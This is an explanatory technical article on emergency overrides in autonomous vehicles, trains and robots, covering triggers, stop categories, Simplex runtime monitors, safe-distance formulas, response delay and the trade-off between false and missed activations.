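# Emergency overrides in robots and autonomous vehicles: how they are triggered, how they fail and how they are designed

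## What a context-triggered safety rule is

A context-triggered safety rule is a rule in a machine's control system that takes precedence over normal operation while some condition holds. For example, a driverless car pulls over when an ambulance comes up behind it, a train brakes by itself after its driver passes a red signal, and a surgical robot freezes its instruments when the surgeon looks up from the viewer. Engineers have many overlapping names for these rules (emergency stop, protective stop, fallback, failsafe), so it helps to call them all overrides.

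Overrides are almost always idle, but when one is needed it has to work immediately, often on poor evidence, such as a siren that is hard to locate among tall buildings or two sensors on the same joint that give different readings. Much of the engineering practice developed around factory machines, for which stopping is usually the right response. Stopping is less obviously right for a car in the fast lane or a robot with a needle inside a patient, and this difference causes many of the hard problems in the field.

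### From siren to restart

When an ambulance approaches a driverless taxi from behind on a city street in California, the relevant traffic law is *Vehicle Code section 21806*. It applies on the "immediate approach" of an authorized emergency vehicle that is sounding a siren and showing at least one red light visible from 1,000 feet ahead. This is the *condition*, the state of the world that the rule is about.

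The car cannot observe the condition directly, so it relies on *sensing*, which means gathering evidence through microphones, cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017), from Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes an early stage of this work. Police cars, motorcycles, ambulances and fire trucks from Chandler, Arizona, trailed, passed and led the company's minivans through a day and into the night, while the sensors recorded them at various speeds, distances and angles. The siren is often the first evidence, as it is for human drivers. But the California law also requires the emergency vehicle to show a red light, so a siren alone does not meet the condition.

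The *decision* is the step where the system uses the evidence to determine whether the rule applies now and to this car. It can depend on where a siren is coming from. Waymo's minivans might pull over for a siren behind them but yield at the intersection for one ahead. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) describes one of its cars waiting at a light and staying put when the light turned green, because an ambulance was coming from the right. To a driver waiting behind, a car correctly following an override like this can look stalled.

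The next part of the rule is the *action*. California law requires drivers to move immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for police and fire crews, states that the car pulls over for flashing lights behind it once it finds a safe place. The software has to reconcile "immediately" with "a safe place". The right action also depends on the vehicle. Because a streetcar cannot steer to the curb, the same law requires it only to stop clear of the intersection.

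The last part is the *release*, the event that ends the emergency mode. By law, drivers who stop for the ambulance stay stopped until it has passed, so its passing is the release. A police traffic stop also begins with flashing lights behind the car and a stop at the roadside, but the car stays there until the police stop ends. Waymo's staff can lower the windows remotely, speak to the officer and confirm that the car may continue. If the software confuses the two situations, the car either drives away from a police officer or sits at the curb long after the ambulance has gone.

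### Adding a limit or lifting one

Pulling over is a protective override, which adds a limit to what the machine may do, such as a requirement to stop, slow down or keep away. Some emergencies instead require an exception, which lifts a rule that normally protects people. For example, an exception might let the car cross a solid line when the ambulance cannot get through otherwise.

A false trigger is usually more dangerous when the rule lifts a limit than when it adds one. If a car pulls over for an ambulance that does not exist, it loses half a minute and perhaps surprises the driver behind, but if it crosses a solid line, it enters the oncoming lane without the protection that the line normally gives. A missed trigger is usually more dangerous when the rule adds a limit. When a protective override fails to trigger, people are exposed to the harm it exists to prevent, whereas a car that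 fails to use an exception holds up the ambulance but still obeys the ordinary rules that everyone around it expects. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence before lifting a limit than before adding one. This is a rule of thumb, since a false stop on a highway can also kill.

Technicians sometimes have to run a machine with its guard removed. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, allows this exception only if other protections replace the guard. The mode selector must disable all other control modes, allow hazardous movement only while the operator holds a control, restrict that movement to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent anyone from triggering it by touching the machine's sensors. If the manufacturer cannot meet all four requirements at once, it must provide other measures that make the work zone safe. The emergency stop overrides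 every mode, including this one.

### What sets an override off

A trigger is whatever activates the override in practice, and triggers come in three kinds.

A machine's software can use data from the machine's own sensors to judge whether there is an emergency, as in the siren case. On a train, the brakes come on when a speed sensor on the axle shows that the train is above its limit. In a surgical robot, the controller stops the arm if two sensors on the same joint report different angles, because the instrument's calculated position may be wrong.

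When a safety rule is triggered by a signal from outside, someone else has already made the judgment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules under which local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone electronically. The operating company must direct its cars to leave the zone within two minutes of receiving the message, and no others may enter while the incident lasts. A train can receive a radio alarm that orders every train in the area to halt. In an operating room, a nurse can press the emergency stop on the robot. None of these machines has to recognize a fire, an obstructed track or a bleeding patient, but each depends on the signal being genuine. A siren falls between an outside signal and a condition the machine must recognize for itself, because the ambulance crew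 means it as a signal but the car's software must pick it out from all other sounds.

An override can also fire when an expected signal stops. A backup computer in a car can take over when the main computer no longer sends its regular "still working" pulse. Many trains brake if the driver lets go of a pedal or fails to answer a periodic prompt. A surgical robot can lock its instruments when a sensor at the viewer no longer detects the surgeon's head. With this design, a broken wire or dead transmitter causes a stop instead of going unnoticed, but unreliable connections also cause unnecessary stops.

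One clause of the European regulation covers all three kinds. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it receives a stop signal, if the system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. (It must also stop if the driver loses control.)

### Alarms, interlocks and ordinary control

An alarm informs people but does not change what the machine does. The same regulation requires a machine to give a sound or light warning before it starts if an operator cannot make sure that the danger zone is empty and the control system cannot block a start while someone is inside. The warning must come early enough for people to get out or prevent the start, but if nobody reacts, the machine starts anyway.

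An interlock prevents a machine from starting. Waymo's car, for example, will not drive itself while any door is open, and the company advises first responders to open a door and keep it open until they have turned the car off or cut its low-voltage power. An interlock also acts as an override when it stops a machine that is already running. European law requires the interlock on a machine guard to block starting until the guard is closed, and to issue a stop command if the guard opens while the machine is running.

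Ordinary control is everything the machine does to carry out its task, including much that looks cautious. When a car slows down behind a slower truck, its controller is balancing distance, comfort and progress, as it does throughout the trip. An override removes options from that calculation. A practical test is whether the normal controller's choice still counts while the condition holds. If the planning software decides to go at a green light but the car stays stopped, an override is active.

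### How a machine stops, and how long it stays stopped

"Stop" can mean several things physically. The usual vocabulary comes from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives it in brief:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce motion) immediately.
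- Category 1 keeps the power on long enough to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

When a robot arm makes a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path before it stops. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it slows. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered, so they can hold a position or a load and the arm can resume quickly, but they can also move if the controller malfunctions. For this reason, European law requires the machine to monitor and maintain any stop that leaves the energy supply on. The choice of category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric. The 2006 edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

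Cutting power is not always safe, even in a factory. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running during the stop, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. An electromagnetic chuck releases the workpiece when it loses power.

ISO 13850 also contains the classic statement of latching, which means that the machine stays in emergency mode until someone deliberately resets it, even if the trigger has gone. The stop command must persist until a manual reset, because a button press lasts only a second and the person who pressed it may still have a hand in the machine. Start commands must have no effect before the reset, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving, so restarting it takes at least two separate human acts. The 2006 edition went further and allowed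 the reset only at the place where the stop had been triggered, so someone had to go there. The latch is usually a mechanical part of the button, and IEC (2026) has just issued a second edition of its standard for such devices, replacing one from 1997.

ISO also requires that people be able to press the emergency stop button without first having to consider the consequences. The designer must consider them in advance and make sure that the stop creates no additional hazards. This is demanding even for a press or a saw, and it may be impossible for a machine whose safest response depends on traffic or on the stage of an operation. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

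Some overrides should not latch, that is, stay active until someone resets them. A driverless taxi that needed a technician to reset it each time an ambulance passed would soon block the streets. European law lets machinery in automatic mode restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. After an emergency stop, however, releasing the button must not restart the machine by itself, only allow it to be restarted.

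### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Sometimes the emergency is a failure of the machine itself. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard partly by how likely the driver is to regain control, which cannot be applied when there is no driver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) instead consider how well the vehicle can hand control to its own fallback, and they sort fallbacks by the state they leave the vehicle in. A fail-safe system goes straight to a safe state by making a controlled stop. A fail-operational system has enough duplicated or diverse equipment to continue at full performance. A fail-degraded system falls between the two and continues with reduced abilities, for instance to reach the shoulder.

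Trains can usually be fail-safe, because the signaling system keeps other trains away from one that has stopped. An aircraft in flight has to be at least partly fail-operational, since it has nowhere to stop. A driverless car needs some of each. Waymo duplicates critical systems such as sensors, computing, steering and braking. For example, a second steering system can keep the car controllable until it reaches a stable stopped state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

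Duplicated equipment doesn't guarantee that a fallback will work. Shinde and colleagues point out that the shoulder may be blocked or the sun may be blinding the cameras at the moment of failure. They propose grading a fallback twice on the same four-step scale, once for what it is designed to do and once for what tests show it can do in a given kind of scene. If the tested grade is worse, the developer should qualify its claims about the fallback, test further or restrict where the car drives.

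The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Waymo's 2025 guide lists freeways, city streets and rural roads at all speed limits, day and night, in rain and fog, but only inside mapped service areas when there is no human driver. Widespread snow or ice limits operation. Leaving the domain, for example when it starts to snow, can trigger a fallback even if every part of the car works.

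### Right and wrong activations

An override can go wrong in two ways, whatever triggers it. It can activate when there is no emergency (a false activation) or fail to activate when there is one (a missed activation).

| | Override fires | Override does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | Car: it pulls over and the ambulance gets past. Train: it stops short of an obstructed track. Surgical robot: a faulty arm halts before it tears tissue. | Missed activation. Car: the ambulance waits behind it. Train: it runs through a red signal into an occupied section. Surgical robot: the faulty arm keeps moving inside the patient. |
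| **No emergency** | False activation. Car: it brakes for a siren in a radio advertisement and the car behind hits it. Train: it stands between stations while others queue behind it. Surgical robot: the arms lock in mid-operation and the patient spends longer under anesthesia. | Car: it drives on through the green light. Train: it arrives on time. Surgical robot: the surgeon finishes the stitch. |

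## How a machine decides to switch to emergency behaviour

An override can respond to a real emergency and still fail because it starts too late. If a car begins braking one meter from a pedestrian, its software has identified the danger correctly, but the brakes can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance how early a machine must switch to emergency behavior, which depends on what that behavior can achieve and how quickly it can start.

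### Two controllers and a monitor

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out its principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The software that drives or flies best is usually too complex to verify, that is, to prove that it always meets its safety requirements. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis from Sha's group, described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

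*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrated the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she has not. She can still use the fast one if a small verified program stops it from adding, deleting or changing items and then checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whatever bugs the fast program has.

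This doesn't carry over directly to a moving machine, because often nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is correct. But software can check something weaker, namely whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. A Simplex system does this in every control cycle:

1. The normal controller, which is capable but unverified, proposes a command.
2. The runtime monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying it out.
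3. If the fallback controller, which is simple and verified, could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback controller takes over.
5. When the machine has recovered, the monitor can return control to the normal controller.

A Simplex monitor overrides the normal controller's commands only when they are unsafe, not when they are merely poor, so a car with one can still take a wrong turn or drive too slowly.

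Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. The unverified component can also be a person. After surgery, some patients press a button to give themselves more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify a patient's behaviour, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

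### The recoverable set

This design depends on step 3, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions for it. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The *recoverable set* is a smaller set of admissible states. If the fallback controller takes over anywhere in the recoverable set, it can keep the machine there from then on.

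A driverless shuttle that is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate). If it is heading for a wall 6 m away, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because it will hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s even with full braking. A monitor that triggers emergency braking only when the state is inadmissible would therefore not trigger it until the crash.

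Switching at exactly 10 m is also too late, because the monitor only acts once per cycle. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts the switch at the point where the machine could leave the safe region before the next update. A common method shrinks the recoverable set by a margin calculated from the cycle length and the fastest rate at which the state can change. If the shuttle's cycle lasts 0.1 s and its normal controller might be accelerating at 3 m/s², the shuttle could travel another meter and reach 10.3 m/s before the brakes come on, so the monitor has to switch at about 11.6 m.

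*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows in simulation that switching to a fallback can come too late to save a mission. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, which made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its fuel budget, and tested each type of monitor in 108 runs. With no monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. A monitor that checked only the current state called for the fallback about 30 times per run, but the success rate stayed at 44% because the mission was often beyond saving by the time a violation appeared. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command several steps ahead raised the success rate to 73% and called for the fallback only about five times per run.

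Success rose with the length of the prediction, from 52% at one step ahead to 54% at two and 72% at four, then barely improved with longer predictions. Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor rejected acceptable commands on drives without faults. This rate rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The irregular pattern may well be due to a small number of runs.

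The recoverable set depends on both the fallback controller and the machine, so better brakes enlarge it. If ice halves the shuttle's braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 20 m, and a monitor that still uses the old distance will switch much too late.

The set may be impossible to calculate exactly for a machine with many moving parts. Designers then use a cautious underestimate, which is safe but makes the machine switch unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews ways to address this. Some systems work out simple switching formulas in advance, so the monitor has little to compute while the machine runs. Others check whole sequences of commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. A third approach replaces the single fallback controller with several layers.

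### The safe distance between two cars

For a car that follows another car, one formula gives the boundary of the recoverable set. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in 2017 as part of a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. The rules turn a driver's legal duty of care into mathematics. For two cars in the same lane and direction, the minimum gap is:

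d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

- d is the minimum safe distance. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v₁ is the speed of the car behind.
- v₂ is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the car behind, from the moment the danger arises until it brakes.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the car behind during that response time.
- b₁ is the braking rate that the car behind will at least achieve ("gentle braking").
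- b₂ is the hardest braking of which the car in front is capable.

The formula covers a bad case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating for ρ seconds before responding with gentle braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 7.5 m at its original speed and another 0.4 m because it is accelerating. It is then traveling at 16.5 m/s and needs 34.0 m to stop. The car in front needs 14.1 m to stop, so the minimum distance is about 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m.

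If the response time is 1.0 s instead, the distance grows to about 42.9 m. The extra half second adds 15 m, twice the distance the car covers in that time at constant speed, because the car may also speed up for longer and then have to brake from a higher speed.

The assumptions about braking matter just as much. If the car behind could always brake at 8 m/s² too, the first distance would shrink from 27.8 m to 10.8 m. Whoever sets these values decides how cautious the car is, and the values can't be derived mathematically. Assuming that the car itself can brake hard lets it drive closer to others, but the guarantee fails if a wet road prevents it from braking that hard.

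*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) summarizes how an unsafe distance triggers an override. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if the distance ahead and the sideways distance are both too short, so a car passing in the next lane does not trigger braking. In a dangerous situation, the car must brake at b₁ or harder until the distance ahead is safe again. The car must brake to a full stop if the other car is oncoming.

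Braking by this rule does not necessarily make a car drive better. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety layers around the same driving model on 160 simulated routes, many of them with unusual hazards. When the rule could trigger braking, the average driving score rose slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of routes driven successfully fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. These results don't isolate the rule's effect, because the braking plan replaced the model's own plan only if a scoring program rated it higher. The car also drove each route only once.

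### The safe distance between a robot and a person

Factory robots that share a space with people use a related calculation. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, and ISO 10218-2:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robot installations, has taken it up. The robot must slow down or stop before a person gets closer than the protective separation distance, which is the sum of:

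- the distance that the person can walk while the robot reacts and comes to a stop
- the distance that the robot moves toward the person before it starts braking
- the robot's braking distance
- an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it
- the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume that the person is walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace. Suppose the robot's arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then takes 0.3 s to stop. The person can walk 0.64 m in those 0.4 s, while the arm travels 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.2 m for reach and 0.1 m for measurement uncertainty gives a separation distance of about 1.2 m. Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

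The car formula subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front, because that car is moving away and cannot stop instantly. The robot formula instead adds the distance the person could cover before the robot stops, because the person may be walking toward the robot and may not react at all. A driver who keeps the minimum distance therefore relies on the physical limit to how quickly the car in front can stop, while the robot has to be able to avoid the collision without the person's help.

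### Correcting commands gradually

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or hands over control. A control barrier function can instead modify the command, and only as much as safety requires. It is a formula, usually written h, for how far the machine is inside the safe region. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The machine may carry out any command that satisfies:

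dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and γ (gamma) is a positive constant the designer chooses. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly closer to the edge and must not fall at all at the edge. In every cycle, a small optimization program finds the permitted command closest to the one the normal controller proposed.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. Then h is the distance minus 0.5 m, and with γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than h meters per second. Its speed limit is 2 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. If the normal controller wants to approach at 0.8 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1.3 m away, then slows it gradually, without a sudden switch to another controller.

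However, this example ignores braking. A heavy machine can't change its speed instantly, so its h has to include the stopping distance, and the designer must again work out the recoverable set. A robot between two people may also have no command that satisfies both constraints, and then it needs a fallback. The two approaches can work together, since some Simplex monitors derive their switching condition from a barrier function, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

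Gradual correction can also leave a machine stuck. *AutoAgent0* does not include barrier functions in its comparison, but it does test a related filter that predicts the car's motion and adjusts its speed along the planned path. With this filter, the success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.8%. In one recorded case, the car braked for an obstacle and stalled behind it until time ran out, because the filter could change the car's speed but could not steer it around the obstacle.

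### Delay

Every formula above contains a response time, which is hard to determine for a real machine. Dehler and colleagues studied a car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a mobile network, which saves computing power on board but takes longer. To measure the response time, they made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of cases, the car responded within 0.319 s when it planned on board and within 0.450 s when the server planned. With the speeds and braking rates of the worked example, these response times give minimum distances of 22.7 m and 26.4 m.

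The car can therefore be too close for remote planning but still far enough away for local planning. In this state, which Dehler and colleagues call "guarded", the server continues to plan while the car prepares to take over. If the gap becomes too short even for the local response time plus the time needed to switch, the car returns to local planning and brakes.

The system prepares by keeping the local planner in warm standby, where it already runs at a low update rate with the emergency settings loaded. In three scenarios with ten triggers each, switching took 53.69 ms on average from warm standby and 95.76 ms from an inactive state. In the worked example, the faster switch reduces the required distance by about 1.2 m. Both switching times are averages, but a safety margin should also cover slower switches.

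They then tried the system in eight drives on public roads, with a second car that deliberately got too close. They added 0.3 s to the response times to make critical situations easier to create. Seven times, the car entered the guarded state and the danger passed without a switch. Six times, the situation became dangerous after the car had prepared in the guarded state. The other four times, it became dangerous without a guarded phase first, so warm standby could not help.

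Using the 99th percentile as the assumed response time also leaves a gap in the guarantee. At ten cycles per second, the car exceeds that time about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very likely be on time. But they note that dense traffic makes such systems slower. If so, slow cycles will tend to cluster in dense traffic, when the distance matters most.

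Delay can be far longer if a stop signal has to wait for the normal controller. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system in which a large language model plans the route and a smaller model steers. In simulation, the language model took between 3 and 19 seconds per decision, which is too slow to handle emergency stops. On a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, a lidar-based monitor handled those instead.

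In the test, a soft obstacle entered a protected zone as the robot walked, sometimes while the language model was busy. Zhou and colleagues compared queued handling, in which the system dealt with the resulting stop event at the next regular control step, with priority handling, in which the event immediately withdrew the robot's permission to move. They also varied whether planning and walking took turns or overlapped. They ran 30 trials of each combination, over five routes and three timings of the event. They counted the robot as halted only when its separately measured speed stayed below a threshold, not when the software acknowledged the stop.

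| Planning and walking | Stop events | Missed stops | Time to halt (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | Queued | 7 of 30 | 1,840 ms |
| Take turns | Priority | 2 of 30 | 420 ms |
| Overlap | Queued | 5 of 30 | 1,310 ms |
| Overlap | Priority | 0 of 30 | 180 ms |

The detector was the same in all four rows, so the large differences come from what happened after detection. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, a delay of 1,840 ms can mean almost two meters of movement, compared with less than 20 cm for 180 ms. The benefit of priority handling is convincing, but the zero missed stops came from only 30 trials, so the true rate could still be close to 10%.

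A monitor can also fail by not running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller execute correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the normal controller, but not against an operating-system crash that stops the monitor. Sha's group worked on one remedy, building the verified part directly into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

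### When the fallback is not enough

Even a timely switch helps only if the fallback controller can handle the situation. In Tsai and Hariri's simulation, 30 runs failed under the best monitor, although the fallback had come on in all of them. It could only keep the car in its lane and slow down. Traffic was dense in 21 of these runs, the car violated a basic driving-safety limit in 24, and late or absent detection contributed to only nine (the categories overlap). For this system, a better fallback would probably prevent more failures than a better monitor. The result also shows how far a practical system can be from the Simplex ideal, in which the designer has proved that the fallback works wherever the monitor might activate it.

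*AutoAgent0* reports that the driving model alone had 0.445 collisions per route and succeeded on 63.4% of routes. Adding a program that checked each plan and switched to cautious driving if it rejected one cut collisions to 0.095 per route, but also lowered success to 60.0%. Better information about the surroundings improved both figures, to 0.050 collisions and 74.0% success, because the checker missed fewer pedestrians and rejected fewer plans over objects that weren't there.

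The last addition was a vision-language model (a language model that also interprets images), which could choose maneuvers such as creeping forward, going around an obstacle or reversing. The success rate rose to 83.4%, but collisions also rose, to 0.145 per route, since a car that tries to get past a blockage hits more things than one that stays still.

Using a vision-language model as the fallback departs from Sha's principle, because the component that takes over in an emergency is now one of the most complex in the car. The rule-based checker still has to approve each maneuver, but the model takes seconds to decide, so something simpler has to keep the car safe in the meantime.

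### Switching back

When the danger has passed, the monitor has to decide when to return control. Suppose a car brakes whenever the gap is less than 27.8 m and resumes normal driving whenever it is more. At 27.7 m it brakes until the gap grows to 27.9 m, then the normal controller speeds up and the gap shrinks again. The car could lurch back and forth several times a minute, or several times a second if the measurement is noisy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that switching rapidly between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

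That paper's remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period during which the fallback controller stays in charge so that the machine can settle. The delay applies only to the return to normal control, because a machine that had to wait before entering emergency mode would be unsafe.

Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for entry and exit, as a thermostat does. The car might start braking at 27.8 m but resume normal driving only at 33 m, so small fluctuations no longer switch it back and forth. Dehler and colleagues do something similar. In the worked example, their car would abandon remote planning when a check fails at about 24.2 m, and return to it only at 26.4 m, where the gap is safe for the longer remote response time. A wider interval between the thresholds prevents more needless switching but keeps the machine in its restricted mode for longer.

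Neither method helps if a new danger arises. In one of the road drives, remote planning resumed two seconds after the gap became safe, and the second car forced another switch about a second and a half later.

The handover can also cause a jolt, because the two controllers may issue quite different commands at that moment. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the commands. In ordinary Simplex, the normal controller has a weight of 1 and the fallback 0, and the switch swaps these weights at once. The dynamic version adjusts the weights according to the situation, so the machine carries out a mixture of both commands. This is smoother, but a proof that the fallback controller is safe does not cover a mixture, so the designer must show separately that the transition is safe.

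Some emergency modes latch, meaning they stay on until they are reset, as stops do on Zhou and colleagues' robot. Even after a reset, the robot needs fresh sensor data and a new permission before it moves. Each permission has a version number so that an old command, such as one the slow language model was still working on when the robot stopped, can't restart the robot. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sending outdated commands. The robot accepted an outdated command in 8 of 30 trials with queued handling and alternating planning, and in one trial with priority handling and overlapping planning.

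## False activation and missed activation

The safe-distance formulas determine how early a machine has to act, but only if it has correctly identified what is in front of it. Its software has to infer this from evidence such as a radar echo, a shape in a camera image or a sound that may be a siren. An override that activates on weak evidence will stop the machine for shadows, while one that requires strong evidence will sometimes let it hit someone. With a given set of sensors, reducing one error generally increases the other, so the designer has to decide how much of each to accept.

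### How sure the machine has to be

Suppose the software estimates that there is a real emergency with probability p. Activating the override is a mistake if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false activation. Doing nothing is a mistake if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Activation is the cheaper choice when

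p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly on a quiet street, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore brake even when it estimates a 98% chance that nobody is there. On an icy highway with a truck close behind, a needless stop might be 20 times as bad as on the quiet street, which would raise the threshold to 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%.

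The same formula explains why an exception needs stronger evidence than a protective override. Suppose the harm of wrongly crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane is 50 on the same scale, and the harm of holding up an ambulance is 10. The car should cross only if it estimates a greater than 83% chance that the ambulance is real and needs the space.

Both sides of the inequality are hard to fill in. A missed activation hurts the pedestrian, while a false one hurts the passengers or the driver behind, so weighing these harms is partly a moral judgment. Estimating the probability is a technical problem. Detection software usually produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the software is right 90% of the time. The developer has to measure how often it is right at each score, and the results may change at night or in rain.

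The formula also allows only two options, triggering the fallback immediately or not at all, although a real machine can slow down gently, warn a driver or wait a tenth of a second for another reading. Waiting makes sense if the next reading is likely to show whether the fallback is needed and the fallback can still prevent the harm after that reading.

### Rare emergencies

Suppose a car's software checks for an emergency ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and gives a false positive once in a million checks. The car will then make a false stop about every 28 hours. Suppose also that a real emergency arises once in 10,000 hours and that the software catches 99% of them. In 10,000 hours, the car will brake on average 360 times without cause and 0.99 times for a real emergency, so only about 0.27% of its activations are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would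 have to fall to about one in 364 million checks.

This is the base-rate problem. When emergencies are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces more false alarms than real ones. Such a detector may still be worth having. Each time it fires, the odds are about 364 to 1 against a real emergency, so by the cost formula braking is right if a missed emergency is more than 364 times as bad as a false stop. That is plausible for a car that brakes briefly on an empty street when not braking might kill a child, but much less plausible for a loaded truck that makes a sudden full stop on a highway.

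Errors in successive checks are not independent, although the calculation of one false stop every 28 hours assumes they are. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if the shadow of a bridge causes a false positive in one, it will probably cause another in the next. If a typical error lasts for 20 images, the 360 false positives make up only 18 separate stops, or one about every 560 hours, and about 5% of all activations are real. The stops will also be unevenly spread. A driver who commutes under a bridge that casts such a shadow might experience one every sunny morning, while most drivers never do.

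Braking only after two positive checks in a row would reduce false stops to one in about 28 million hours if errors were independent. But it would prevent almost none of the false stops caused by a shadow that is still there at the next check, a tenth of a second later.

### Letting sensors vote

Several sensors can be more reliable than repeated readings from one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a machine has three sensors, and each is wrong 1% of the time, both when there is an emergency and when there isn't. The designer can set the override to activate when any one sensor reports an emergency, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

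If three sensors each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as dense fog. Each sensor still errs about 1% of the time, but all three err together in 0.1% of cases, and voting can't correct those errors.

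| Sensors needed to activate | False, independent | Missed, independent | False, shared cause | Missed, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 2.77% | 0.10% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.10% | 2.77% |

If errors are independent, two-of-three voting makes both kinds of error about 34 times rarer than with a single sensor. The shared cause reduces this to eight times. It affects one-of-three voting far more, making missed activations only ten times rarer instead of 10,000 times. If half of the errors had a shared cause, two-of-three voting would only halve the error rate.

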